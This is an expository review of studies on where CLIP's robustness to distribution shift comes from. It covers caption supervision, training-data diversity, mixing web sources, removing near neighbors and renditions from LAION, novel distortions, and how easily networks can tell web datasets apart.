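To test whether captions help explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. The standard ImageNet training set has only labels, but an older release listed the web address of every image. For the images from Flickr, they retrieved the title, description and tags, then matched the pictures to the standard training set. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, a little over a third of the original. Flickr users wrote the text for their own purposes, but it includes the class name for 94% of the images.

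They then trained two kinds of model, both using a ResNet-50 as the image network. One learned from the captions by CLIP's method, and the other was an ordinary classifier that learned from the labels. When trained on all the images, the caption model reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for the classifier. Classifiers trained on fewer images allow a fairer comparison of robustness because their ImageNet accuracy is closer to the caption model's.

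| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The caption model scores between the two classifiers on ImageNetV2 and, barely, on ImageNet-R, as expected from its standard accuracy. It scores below both on sketches and above both on ObjectNet. So captions may help a little with ObjectNet, but neither kind of model is nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

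Half a million captions may be too few for a text encoder to learn much about language. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captions. ImageNet accuracy rose to as much as 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

Their other test used YFCC-15M, the 14.8 million YFCC images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP's method does produce extra robustness from this data, and they tried to get the same robustness from the images with almost no language. They started with a network trained on the images alone by SimCLR, which, like DINOv2, learns from altered copies of photographs. Then they searched the text for ImageNet class names, labeled each image whose text named exactly one class, and discarded the rest. This left 1.7 million labeled images, about 11% of the total, spread very unevenly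 across classes, with 280,351 images in one class and a single image in another.

After fine-tuning on these labels, the network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and models trained on YFCC were consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet. That difference between datasets is the main positive evidence that the training distribution explains CLIP's robustness, since the other tests only rule out other explanations. The experiment shows that a model can become robust without learning from whole captions, but language still played some part, because the captions supplied the labels and determined which photographs entered YFCC-15M.

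A similar comparison on more datasets gave less consistent results. In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) also trained classifiers on labels extracted from captions. When trained on LAION or CC images, these classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP-style models, but when trained on YFCC they were always less robust. With 2.2 million YFCC images, for example, the CLIP-style model scored 16.7% on ImageNet and 10.8% under shift, while the classifier scored 15.1% and 8.4%. Fang and colleagues' classifier had first learned from all 15 million images, which may account for the different result on YFCC. Either way, the effect of captions seems to depend on the dataset, and experiments on one or two datasets can miss this.

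Captions can also improve a model's features without changing its effective robustness. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP's method with SimCLR, using the same images, image network and image alterations for both. They then trained linear probes for 12 other tasks, such as recognizing aircraft, flowers and pets. The table gives average accuracy on these tasks.

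| Training images | SimCLR, no captions | CLIP's method |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, 120,000 images with captions by paid annotators | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| YFCC, 100,000 images | 55.5 | 34.7 |
| YFCC, 500,000 images | 55.4 | 58.8 |

The captions in the small YFCC sample seriously hurt CLIP's performance, because people who post photographs rarely describe what they show. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced these captions with machine-written descriptions, CLIP's score on the 100,000 images rose from 34.7 to 54.8. With enough data, even the original captions were useful, and giving SimCLR more images did not close its gap with CLIP. The probes measure how well features transfer to new tasks, without adjusting for standard accuracy, so Santurkar and colleagues call their work complementary to that of Fang and colleagues.

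### Prompts and the loss function

Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred ways of writing the prompts for a trained CLIP model. They used OpenAI's templates, bare class names, or class names surrounded by random words, and varied the number of templates and synonyms. Some choices raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. Replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because accuracy on the original and shifted test sets falls toward chance and the gap between them shrinks.

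To test the loss, they looked at SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, three contrastive methods that learn from images alone. Models pretrained on ImageNet with these methods had little or no effective robustness. (A method that trains a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture did somewhat better, for reasons Fang and colleagues leave open, but it was still much less robust than CLIP.)

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion, because CLIP's contrastive loss did not by itself make a model more robust. They trained a model on ImageNet-Captions with this loss but replaced each caption with a phrase such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The model scored 50.5% on ImageNet, close to the ordinary classifier's 48.7%. Under distribution shift, it did slightly worse than the classifier on ImageNetV2 and clearly worse on renditions, where it scored 17.4% against 21.5%.

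None of these experiments trained a model on web images without a contrastive loss, so a model might still need that loss to benefit from such images. The experiments on the loss used ImageNet's images. The YFCC experiment removed most of the language but used SimCLR, which has a contrastive loss.

### Ordinary classifiers with better data

Experiments with ordinary classifiers can settle that point. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 with class labels and the standard classification loss. Many models in earlier studies were wrong more often than right, so conclusions about better models depended on the trend continuing. To avoid this, they narrowed the task to 100 ImageNet classes, on which a small training set is enough for high accuracy. Their dataset, JANuS, combines images of these classes from ImageNet,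 OpenImages (another labeled collection), LAION and YFCC. The right-hand column below shows the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

| Training data for the ResNet-50 | Approximate images | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| The same plus OpenImages | 240,000 | 90.4 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
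| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| JANuS plus YFCC | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |

On these 100 classes, the model trained on 2.4 million images was about as accurate and robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. This is good evidence that neither captions nor a contrastive loss is necessary for this robustness. But CLIP can also recognize thousands of other things, so the two models aren't equivalent.

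The two rows with 1.2 million images are the most direct test of the training distribution's effect. The JANuS model was 4.8 points less accurate than the ImageNet model on standard images but 15 points more accurate under shift. JANuS has about ten times as many images per tested class, because it has no images of the other 900 classes, but that alone should have raised its standard accuracy too. A ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet collection, with more than 10 million images, averaged only 53.8% under shift.

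Feuer and colleagues also found that the choice of network matters more than earlier work had suggested. Among models trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, the recent VOLO recognized 55% of sketches, compared with 25% for the much older VGG-16. These scores are not adjusted for VOLO being a better classifier in general, which explains part of the gap. But Feuer and colleagues also report that some newer networks depart from the earlier linear trend between accuracy on standard images and accuracy on shifted ones, so data may not be the only source of robustness.

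### What makes one distribution more diverse

The evidence so far favors the training distribution as the explanation for CLIP's robustness, but the evidence that diversity is the property that matters is weaker. Fang and colleagues compared datasets but did not measure how diverse they were. Swapping ImageNet for YFCC changes how often each class appears, what the photographs look like, and how people chose them. ImageNet-Captions and YFCC both consist of Flickr pictures, so the difference cannot simply be that one came from the web. A more plausible difference is how each dataset's makers selected images.

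Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, investigated selection by trying to rebuild ImageNet from LAION. They chose images whose captions contained the name of an ImageNet class and closely matched its dictionary definition. Matching the definition helps exclude other meanings of the name; "puma", for instance, usually means the shoe brand. They did not use the images themselves for selection, except to remove unsafe ones and those with the class name written in them. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 classes.

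Models trained on ImageNet lose 5 to 12 points of accuracy on LAIONet. Its images do not seem harder in general, since CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the two datasets differs by only about 2 points, but they are more varied. Shirali and Hardt measured the similarity of every pair of images within a class, using the cosine between their CLIP features. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were significantly less alike than ImageNet's, and ImageNet models did worst in the classes where this difference was large.

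Their explanation is that a caption limits how much the selection process can distort the pictures. Write X for an image, T for its text, and S = 1 if the dataset's makers select it. If they look only at the text, then

p(X | T, S = 1) = p(X | T)

Among pictures with the same caption, the selected ones are no different from the rest. ImageNet's makers instead showed candidate pictures to crowd workers, who could reject an odd-looking teapot regardless of its caption, so the remaining teapots were typical ones.

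Three further tests support this account:

- ImageNetV2 exists in three versions, whose images were approved by an average of 73%, 85% and 93% of workers. The version with the least agreement was the most varied and the most like LAIONet.
- Some pictures in ImageNet-Captions have text that fits many other classes better than their own, so the text alone is unlikely to explain why they were chosen.
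- When Shirali and Hardt replaced ImageNet pictures with LAION pictures that had nearly the same text, the new images were significantly more varied in almost 70% of the classes.

The comparison of ImageNetV2 versions is the most convincing of these, because the versions come from the same source but differ in how strictly images were selected. LAION is a less pure example of selection by text, because its CLIP filter uses the image as well as the caption.

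Shirali and Hardt showed that ImageNet models struggle with more varied images, but they did not train models on LAIONet to see whether variety makes them robust. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did train on LAIONet in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, but they studied a different kind of robustness, namely how little a model's accuracy on a class depends on its number of training images. That number varies enormously in web data. They loosened the match required between caption and class, which let in more varied pictures, while keeping the total at about 450,000 images. Accuracy then depended less on class size.

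Variety, more descriptive captions and larger datasets all helped, while extreme imbalance between classes made models more biased. Wen and colleagues also traced part of CLIP's advantage to its training method. Each batch contains only some of the possible classes, so common classes do not compete with rare ones at every step. An ordinary classifier gained much of the same protection when it chose among only a random subset of classes at each step. CLIP's method may therefore help with uneven data even if it adds nothing to effective robustness.

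Ramanujan and colleagues tested variety within classes more directly. They kept the labels and the number of images fixed but drew each class from more or fewer subclasses, such as breeds of dog, and found no difference in robustness on iWildCam. It also made no difference whether they used four times as many classes or four times as many images per class, or whether they pretrained on animals or inanimate objects. The last result is surprising because iWildCam is entirely about animals. But its shift is a change of camera and location, and there is no obvious reason why seeing more breeds of dog should prepare a network for that.

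### Drawing on more sources

Diversity could also mean gathering images from more places. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six web sources, each with 5 to 15 million image-text pairs: YFCC, LAION, CC, WIT, Reddit, and stock images from Shutterstock. No source was best on every shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, CC and Shutterstock did much better than the others on renditions. ImageNetV2 was the only shift on which all six followed the same line.

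Nguyen and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION and found that mixing the sources did not combine their strengths. The models' robustness fell between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. Using all 30 million pairs left the models on nearly the same line, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave much the same result as training one model on the mixture.

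They explain this with a simplified model of learning. Each example belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or −1, and its features are yθ plus random noise, where θ is the direction that separates the classes in the training data. The standard and shifted test sets have their own directions, θ₁ and θ₂, and their own ratios of signal to noise, ρ₁ and ρ₂. After a conversion similar to log-odds, the two accuracies a₁ and a₂ of a linear classifier satisfy

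a₂ ≈ [cos(θ₂, θ) ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ) ρ₁)] × a₁

The number of training examples affects a₁ and a₂ but cancels out of the fraction in brackets. This matches the finding that random subsampling moves models along a line instead of off it. The training distribution affects the fraction through θ. Mixing two datasets averages their directions, and the fraction for the average direction always lies between the fractions for the two datasets.

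Dilution is unavoidable in the theorem only because the classifier is so simple. It has a single direction, so it cannot use one set of cues for sketches and another for photographs. A deep network could in principle use different cues for each, so the experiments with CLIP are more informative than the theorem.

"Dilution" also describes a mixture only in comparison with the best source for each test. Someone who doesn't know what kind of images a model will be used on might reasonably prefer a mixture that is never the worst. And mixing can help when the original dataset gives poor robustness, as it did when Feuer and colleagues added web images to ImageNet's. The results still undermine the idea that adding sources at random improves a dataset by making it more diverse. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more data from the good ones.

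The same simplified model predicts that filtering a noisy collection with a more robust model will improve robustness, which may help explain why LAION's CLIP filter worked. But *Data as Foundation* (Nguyen, 2026), a dissertation by the first author of the mixing study, reports that aggressive filters tend to fit existing benchmarks too closely and discard useful material, such as images with non-English captions. Nguyen now argues that dataset makers should plan for diversity instead of hoping that filtering preserves it.

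### Adding visual styles one at a time

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested the role of diversity most directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They varied the range of visual styles in the training data while keeping the model the same and the amount of data similar. They started with ImageNet-Captions and other natural photographs, then added clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles in different combinations. In the test below, CLIP models had to name the objects in sketches.

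| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 19.5 |
| Photographs and the other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9 |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

Training on other styles raised accuracy by more than 10 points even though the training data included no images from the collection's sketch category. This supports the claim that diversity causes robustness, at least if diversity means a range of visual styles. The pattern also held with other image networks and with base datasets of up to about 10 million images. Ordinary classifiers also improved with more styles, but CLIP models stayed ahead. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may explain CLIP's lead, which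 would give language a larger role than Fang and colleagues found.

Some added styles improved accuracy on the test style much more than others, and a few slightly reduced it. Adding sketches of classes other than those being tested also gave slightly lower accuracy than adding no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut: if only some classes appear as sketches in training, then a sketch probably shows one of those classes. To check this, they instead used sketches of classes that were not answer options in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. Adding a style for only some classes can therefore create a new spurious correlation.

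Generalization failed most clearly on doodles. A model trained on all the other styles and on doodles of some classes recognized 50.7% of new doodles of those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles of classes it had seen only in other styles. Removing captions that named the style did not help. Kempf and colleagues examined the model's intermediate layers and found that it processed doodles more separately from the other styles, so what it had learned about dogs from photographs and paintings did little to help it recognize a doodle of one.

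## Whether the training data already contained images like the test images

Kempf and colleagues knew which styles their models had seen because they assembled the training data themselves. Web-scale collections have no comparable record of their contents. ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so a sketch is a new kind of image for a model trained on it, but the web contains many sketches. A CLIP model that recognizes a drawn teapot may have applied what it learned from photographs of teapots, or it may have trained on thousands of drawn ones. Researchers designed the shift test sets to measure generalization, meaning accuracy on kinds of image that the training data lacks. If web data includes those kinds, high scores may only show that the model trained on similar images.

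Someone who only needs a model to label sketches has no reason to care whether it saw sketches in training. Adding the missing kinds of image to the training data is also a good way to reduce dataset bias. But a model that relies on having seen each kind of image in training will probably fail on kinds its training data lacks, and its ImageNet-Sketch score can't be used to predict that failure.

Training data can overlap with a test set in three ways. If a test image is a pencil drawing of a teapot, the training data can contain the image itself, perhaps slightly cropped; close neighbors, such as another pencil drawing of a similar teapot; or other images in the same style, such as drawings of dogs. OpenAI has kept CLIP's training data private, so most research on this overlap uses LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION collection.

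### Duplicates and close neighbors

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* measures the similarity s of two images as Shirali and Hardt did, by the cosine between their CLIP features. For a test image tᵢ and a training set D, the nearest-neighbor similarity is

sᵢ(D) = max { s(tᵢ, x) : x in D }

A test image's nearest-neighbor similarity is its similarity to the training image most like it. Two images count as near duplicates if their features are almost the same. The right-hand column below gives the share of test images whose nearest neighbor is in LAION-400M rather than ImageNet's training set.

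| Test set | Near duplicates in LAION-400M | Near duplicates in ImageNet | Nearest neighbor in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,553 | 18 | 97.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 297 | 104 | 87.9% |
| ObjectNet | 0 | 0 | 63.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 5 | 10 | 47.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 24 | 10 | 39.0% |
| ImageNet's own test set | 70 | 1,336 | 16.8% |

Too few test images have duplicates in the training data to explain CLIP's scores. ImageNet-Sketch has the most, at 3.1% of its images. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognized up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates. Even if it had missed all of those, its overall accuracy of 49% would be only about 2 points lower. ImageNet classifiers have a similar advantage on the standard ImageNet test, where 2.7% of the images have near duplicates in the training set.

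Close neighbors could matter more. The same CLIP model recognized only 35% of the sketches that had nothing very similar in LAION. This doesn't prove that neighbors help, because a clear, conventional drawing of a teapot is probably both easier to recognize and more likely to have lookalikes online. To test whether they do, the researchers started with a deduplicated version of LAION, containing about 200 million images, and deleted 50, 100 or 150 million of them. They deleted the images most like a test set, the images least like it, or a random selection, and trained a new CLIP model each time.

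Deleting the most similar images lowered accuracy much faster than deleting random ones. Deleting the 100 million least similar images had almost no effect. On tests of handwritten digits and house numbers, deleting the images most like ImageNet's sometimes raised accuracy, which suggests that those images were not simply better training material in general.

### Removing the close neighbors

Deleting 50 million images removes far more than close neighbors. For a more precise test, the researchers used ImageNet as a yardstick. ImageNet's training set also contains images somewhat like the test sketches, so they pruned LAION until its nearest image to each sketch was no closer than ImageNet's. The procedure has three steps:

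1. For each test image tᵢ, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity, sᵢ(ImageNet).
2. Delete every LAION image x for which s(tᵢ, x) is greater than sᵢ(ImageNet).
3. Add ImageNet's training images to what remains, with captions such as "a photo of a teapot", and train a CLIP model from scratch.

After the third step, each test image's nearest neighbor in the training set is exactly as similar to it as its nearest neighbor in ImageNet's training set. The researchers call the full set of these similarities the "similarity gap" between a training set and a test set, so both training sets now have the same gap.

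| Close neighbors removed | Images deleted | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Of ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Of ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.8 | 50.1 | 72.8 | 43.7 |
| Of all five shift sets and ImageNet's test set | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

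Pruning lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same standard accuracy would score about 14%. CLIP's advantage therefore shrank from about 36 points to 31, so close neighbors account for roughly 15% of the original advantage.

This figure is probably too low, even for close neighbors. The pruning equalizes how similar the nearest image is, but not how many images are almost as similar. After pruning, about 8.9 million LAION images still had at least 90% of the maximum allowed similarity to a test sketch, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. The similarity scores also come from a CLIP model, which may miss some resemblances that matter.

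The pruning also left most of the other sketches in place. If the test image was a drawing of a dog, it deleted very similar drawings of dogs but kept drawings of cats and horses. A model could then combine what it had learned about dogs from photographs with what it had learned about drawings from those of other animals. This is a real ability, usually called compositional generalization, but it is less impressive than recognizing a drawing without ever having seen one. The researchers acknowledged this limit. To remove a whole style, they would have needed a reliable way to detect it, which they did not have.

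### Removing a whole style

Some of the same researchers then built such a detector. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted the 200 million LAION images into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases. They began by labeling 19,000 images by hand, mainly by texture. Images that kept the fine texture of real surfaces counted as natural, even with a watermark or an added background. Images with flat or simplified textures, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, counted as renditions. Ambiguous cases included collages, pictures made up mostly of text, and tattoos on a clearly visible arm. One person labeled the images, and two others later relabeled 3,000 of them. The majority label matched the original 93% of the time.

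They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and set a high confidence threshold for accepting an image. In a check on labeled images, the classifiers were right about 98% of the images they accepted as natural and 98% of those they accepted as renditions. The high threshold also made them miss most of the usable images, and they found only 41% of the natural ones and 35% of the renditions. The accepted images still formed two large training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million.

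Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the LAION images, or about 14% by a less strict count, compared with 0.4% and 1.2% for ImageNet. The classifiers also found at least 11 million renditions in the dataset that remained after the pruning study removed the close neighbors of all the test sets.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also had to sort the test sets. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images they labeled by hand, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous, so a model could classify some images correctly without recognizing any renditions. They removed such images from the shift test sets and from DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles and had also supplied the styles for Kempf and colleagues' experiments. Then they trained small CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each. The table gives the models' average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

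| Training data | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding more photographs would probably not make up for the missing styles. Relative to its standard accuracy, the model trained only on natural images was much less robust on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch than other CLIP models, and its robustness was close to that of ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

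Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalization. That is a fair description of the results on renditions, though slightly too strong. Models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what they learned from photographs carried over. The conclusion does not extend to the other shifts. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data.

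The filter may also have changed more than style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in each set, so if some objects appear online mostly as drawings, removing drawings removes most examples of those objects. The natural set also lacks ambiguous images, such as collages of photographs and drawings, which might be especially good at teaching a model how the two correspond. However, adding renditions but no ambiguous images restored the accuracy.

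Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried a method that needs less compute: making an already trained CLIP model forget the styles in DomainNet. They trained a classifier to distinguish the features of DomainNet images from random noise, and trained the image encoder to make the classifier fail. At the same time, they continued ordinary training on 595,000 image-caption pairs to preserve the model's other abilities. Compared with ordinary training alone, this lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches and from 8.2% to 0.3% on its doodles.

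These results are weaker evidence about coverage than the experiments that trained new models. The procedure also lowered accuracy on DomainNet's photographs by 7 points, so it did some general damage. But accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 31.5% to 30.7%. The model seems to have lost something specific to DomainNet's images rather than its general ability to recognize sketches.

### Combining familiar objects with familiar styles

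Removing close neighbors of the test images had a small effect on performance on sketches, while removing all renditions had a large one. Compositional generalization could explain the difference. A model trained on the pruned data could still learn about drawings from those that remained and about the tested objects from photographs, but a model trained only on natural images had no drawings to learn from.

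Kempf and colleagues suggest this explanation, and their experiments give it some support. They tested their models on 15 classes, including axe, lion and saxophone, with all 345 DomainNet classes as possible answers. The table adds results for the other styles to the sketch results given earlier. The middle column shows results for models whose training data included every style except the one tested.

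| Style tested | Photographs only | Other styles added | All styles, including the tested one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 19.5 | 30.1 | 44.3 |
| Clip art | 20.3 | 27.4 | 36.6 |
| Infographics | 11.8 | 13.6 | 18.8 |
| Paintings | 34.1 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Doodles | 0.8 | 4.8 | 51.5 |

The difference between the first and last columns is the gain from full coverage. Training on other styles provided a little over 40% of that gain for sketches and clip art, about a quarter for infographics, 8% for doodles and nothing for paintings. The styles that helped most tended to resemble the one tested: clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, and sketches helped most with clip art. Generalizing to a style absent from the training data may therefore still depend partly on having seen a similar one.

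The closest parallel to training on the pruned LAION data is the model whose training data included sketches, but only of objects that were not possible answers. It reached 36.9% accuracy, achieving 70% of the gain from full coverage. So a model can get most of the benefit without seeing sketches of the tested objects, provided it sees enough other sketches. The parallel is loose because the pruning deleted individual lookalikes instead of whole classes. Kempf and colleagues also say that other factors could still be involved.

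Their experiments also show how well a web dataset can cover a test style without anyone noticing. With no added styles, a model trained on ImageNet-Captions recognized about 20% of the sketches, while one trained on CC recognized 48%. Part of the difference is because CC is many times larger, but Kempf and colleagues note that it also contains many sketches and clip-art images.

CLIP seems to combine objects with other objects more easily than it combines objects with styles. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models on photographs whose objects each appeared in the training data but never all together. The models had to match captions to these photographs, and they did about as well as on familiar combinations. Their performance depended on how often each object had appeared individually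 in the training data, and it was worse for rare objects.

Some of those combinations may not have been new. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object as present in a training example only if both the caption and an image-tagging program identified it. Captions often omit background objects, so a model could have seen a dog beside a bicycle many times without the pair being counted. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) ran more controlled experiments in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They found that models learned to combine concepts when trained on diverse combinations, and that more data alone was not enough. The pretrained CLIP and DINO models they tested did better than chance but were far from perfect.

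### Images that are new even to web-scale models

Another way to separate generalization from coverage is to create images that the web is unlikely to contain. The noise, blur and compression in ImageNet-C no longer qualify. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found similar damage among LAION's images, so they created six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph from small tiles, each a different picture of a similar color. Another covers the photograph with patches of other images, and a third brightens and darkens it in a checkerboard pattern.

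Li and colleagues tested 58 models, most of them on all the distortions at five levels of intensity. They simplified the task to 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, so that they could compare the models with 19 people in a laboratory. One large CLIP model, pretrained on LAION and fine-tuned on ImageNet, gave these results:

| Images | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on the distortions |
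|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Checkerboard lighting | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Color shifts and displaced strips | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Mosaic of other pictures | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Patches of other images | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The right-hand column shows that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify most of the objects. By that standard, the model generalized poorly to several distortions, and including those distortions in the training data made a large difference.

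The models look better when compared with people. The best model for each distortion roughly matched the best person on the mosaics, displaced strips and vertical lines, and was far ahead on the other three. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten the best models on distorted images. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have become better at handling unexpected images, and not only because they saw more kinds of image in training. This is the best evidence here that wider training coverage does not fully explain the improvement, though it does not show how much of the improvement came from web-scale pretraining. Many of the models had also trained on ImageNet photographs, the source of the undistorted pictures, so the kind of photograph was familiar to them even though the distortions were new.

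Fine-tuning doesn't seem to remove the dependence on pretraining. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP models fine-tuned on some styles and tested on another. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbor in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. How closely the model had matched the image to its correct label before fine-tuning predicted accuracy much better, with accuracy close to zero for the worst-matched images and close to perfect for the best-matched ones.

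Even when the training data contains a similar picture, the model still has to learn what the picture shows. Some pictures are hard to recognize, so a poor match does not necessarily mean that the data lacked similar images. But training on additional styles helped little with images that the pretrained model could not already partly recognize.

### How much of the robustness comes from coverage

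For sketches and other renditions, the answer depends on how similar a training image must be to count as like a test image. Duplicates explain at most about 2 points of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and close neighbors explain roughly 15% of its advantage over ImageNet classifiers. A CLIP model trained without renditions is not much more robust to them than an ImageNet classifier, so most of the advantage comes from having renditions in the training data at all. This makes Fang and colleagues' conclusion about the training distribution more specific. On these test sets, the important difference is that web data contains renditions and ImageNet has hardly any.

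ObjectNet is different, since LAION-400M contains no near duplicates of its images. Removing their close neighbors lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, and removing all renditions left CLIP's effective robustness intact. CLIP may be generalizing from ordinary photographs to odd angles and cluttered rooms, or its training data may already cover these conditions, since people post many badly framed photographs taken at home. Neither filtering experiment removed such photographs as a group, which would be hard to do because an unusual viewpoint is much harder to define than a drawing.

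## Whether networks can still tell web datasets apart

LAION and CC contain drawings as well as photographs. In 2024, Liu and He tested whether collections this broad resemble one another by playing Name That Dataset with the six pretraining datasets described earlier. They noted that dataset makers had spent a decade trying to reduce bias, but that neural networks had meanwhile become much better at detecting it.

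Liu and He drew 1 million random images from each dataset for training and 10,000 others for testing. They trained a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern image network with 27 million parameters, to identify which dataset an image came from without its caption. The network classified each test image separately, so it could not use the statistics of a group. They resized each test image so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, then kept only the central 224-by-224 square. The network therefore had no direct access to the image's original size or shape.

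### Accuracy across datasets and networks

Most of the experiments used YFCC, CC and DataComp (YCD). The network identified the right dataset for 84.7% of the YCD test images, compared with 33.3% by chance. Liu and He also tried the other 19 possible sets of three from the six datasets, and some larger combinations. The table gives the easiest and hardest sets of three, along with the larger combinations.

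| Datasets | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC, CC, ImageNet | 33.3 | 92.7 |
| YFCC, CC, DataComp (YCD) | 33.3 | 84.7 |
| YFCC, DataComp, LAION | 33.3 | 72.1 |
| WIT, DataComp, LAION | 33.3 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet, DataComp, LAION | 33.3 | 68.2 |
| CC, DataComp, LAION | 33.3 | 62.8 |
| YCD and WIT | 25.0 | 79.1 |
| YCD, WIT and LAION | 20.0 | 67.4 |
| All six | 16.7 | 69.2 |

Of the 20 sets of three, only the four that contain both DataComp and LAION scored below 80%. The rest scored between 82.8% and 92.7%. Liu and He attribute the confusion between these two datasets to their shared origin in Common Crawl and their similar CLIP filters.

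A classifier that always recognized the third dataset but guessed randomly between DataComp and LAION would score 66.7%, close to two of these four results. The 72.1% with YFCC is slightly higher. Even if the network never made a mistake on a YFCC image, it must have classified about 58% of the DataComp and LAION images correctly, so it could separate them slightly. The low scores do not mean that DataComp and LAION are less biased than the others, since their similar filters may have left similar gaps.

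The choice of network made little difference. AlexNet, a 2012 design, reached 77.8% accuracy on YCD, and three later designs scored between 82.4% and 83.8%. A ConvNeXt with only 7,000 parameters, about 0.03% as many as a ResNet-50, reached 72.4%.

Two other studies have repeated the YCD result. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) reports 82.0% accuracy from the same network with about 23% as much training. Zhuang Liu also co-wrote the original study, but Saleknia and Sabokrou replicated the result independently. They trained three other networks on 10,000 images per dataset and got 84.2% to 86.5% on YCD, and 68.0% to 69.9% when they added WIT and LAION. Their networks were already pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helps explain how they matched Liu and He's accuracy with a hundredth of the images.

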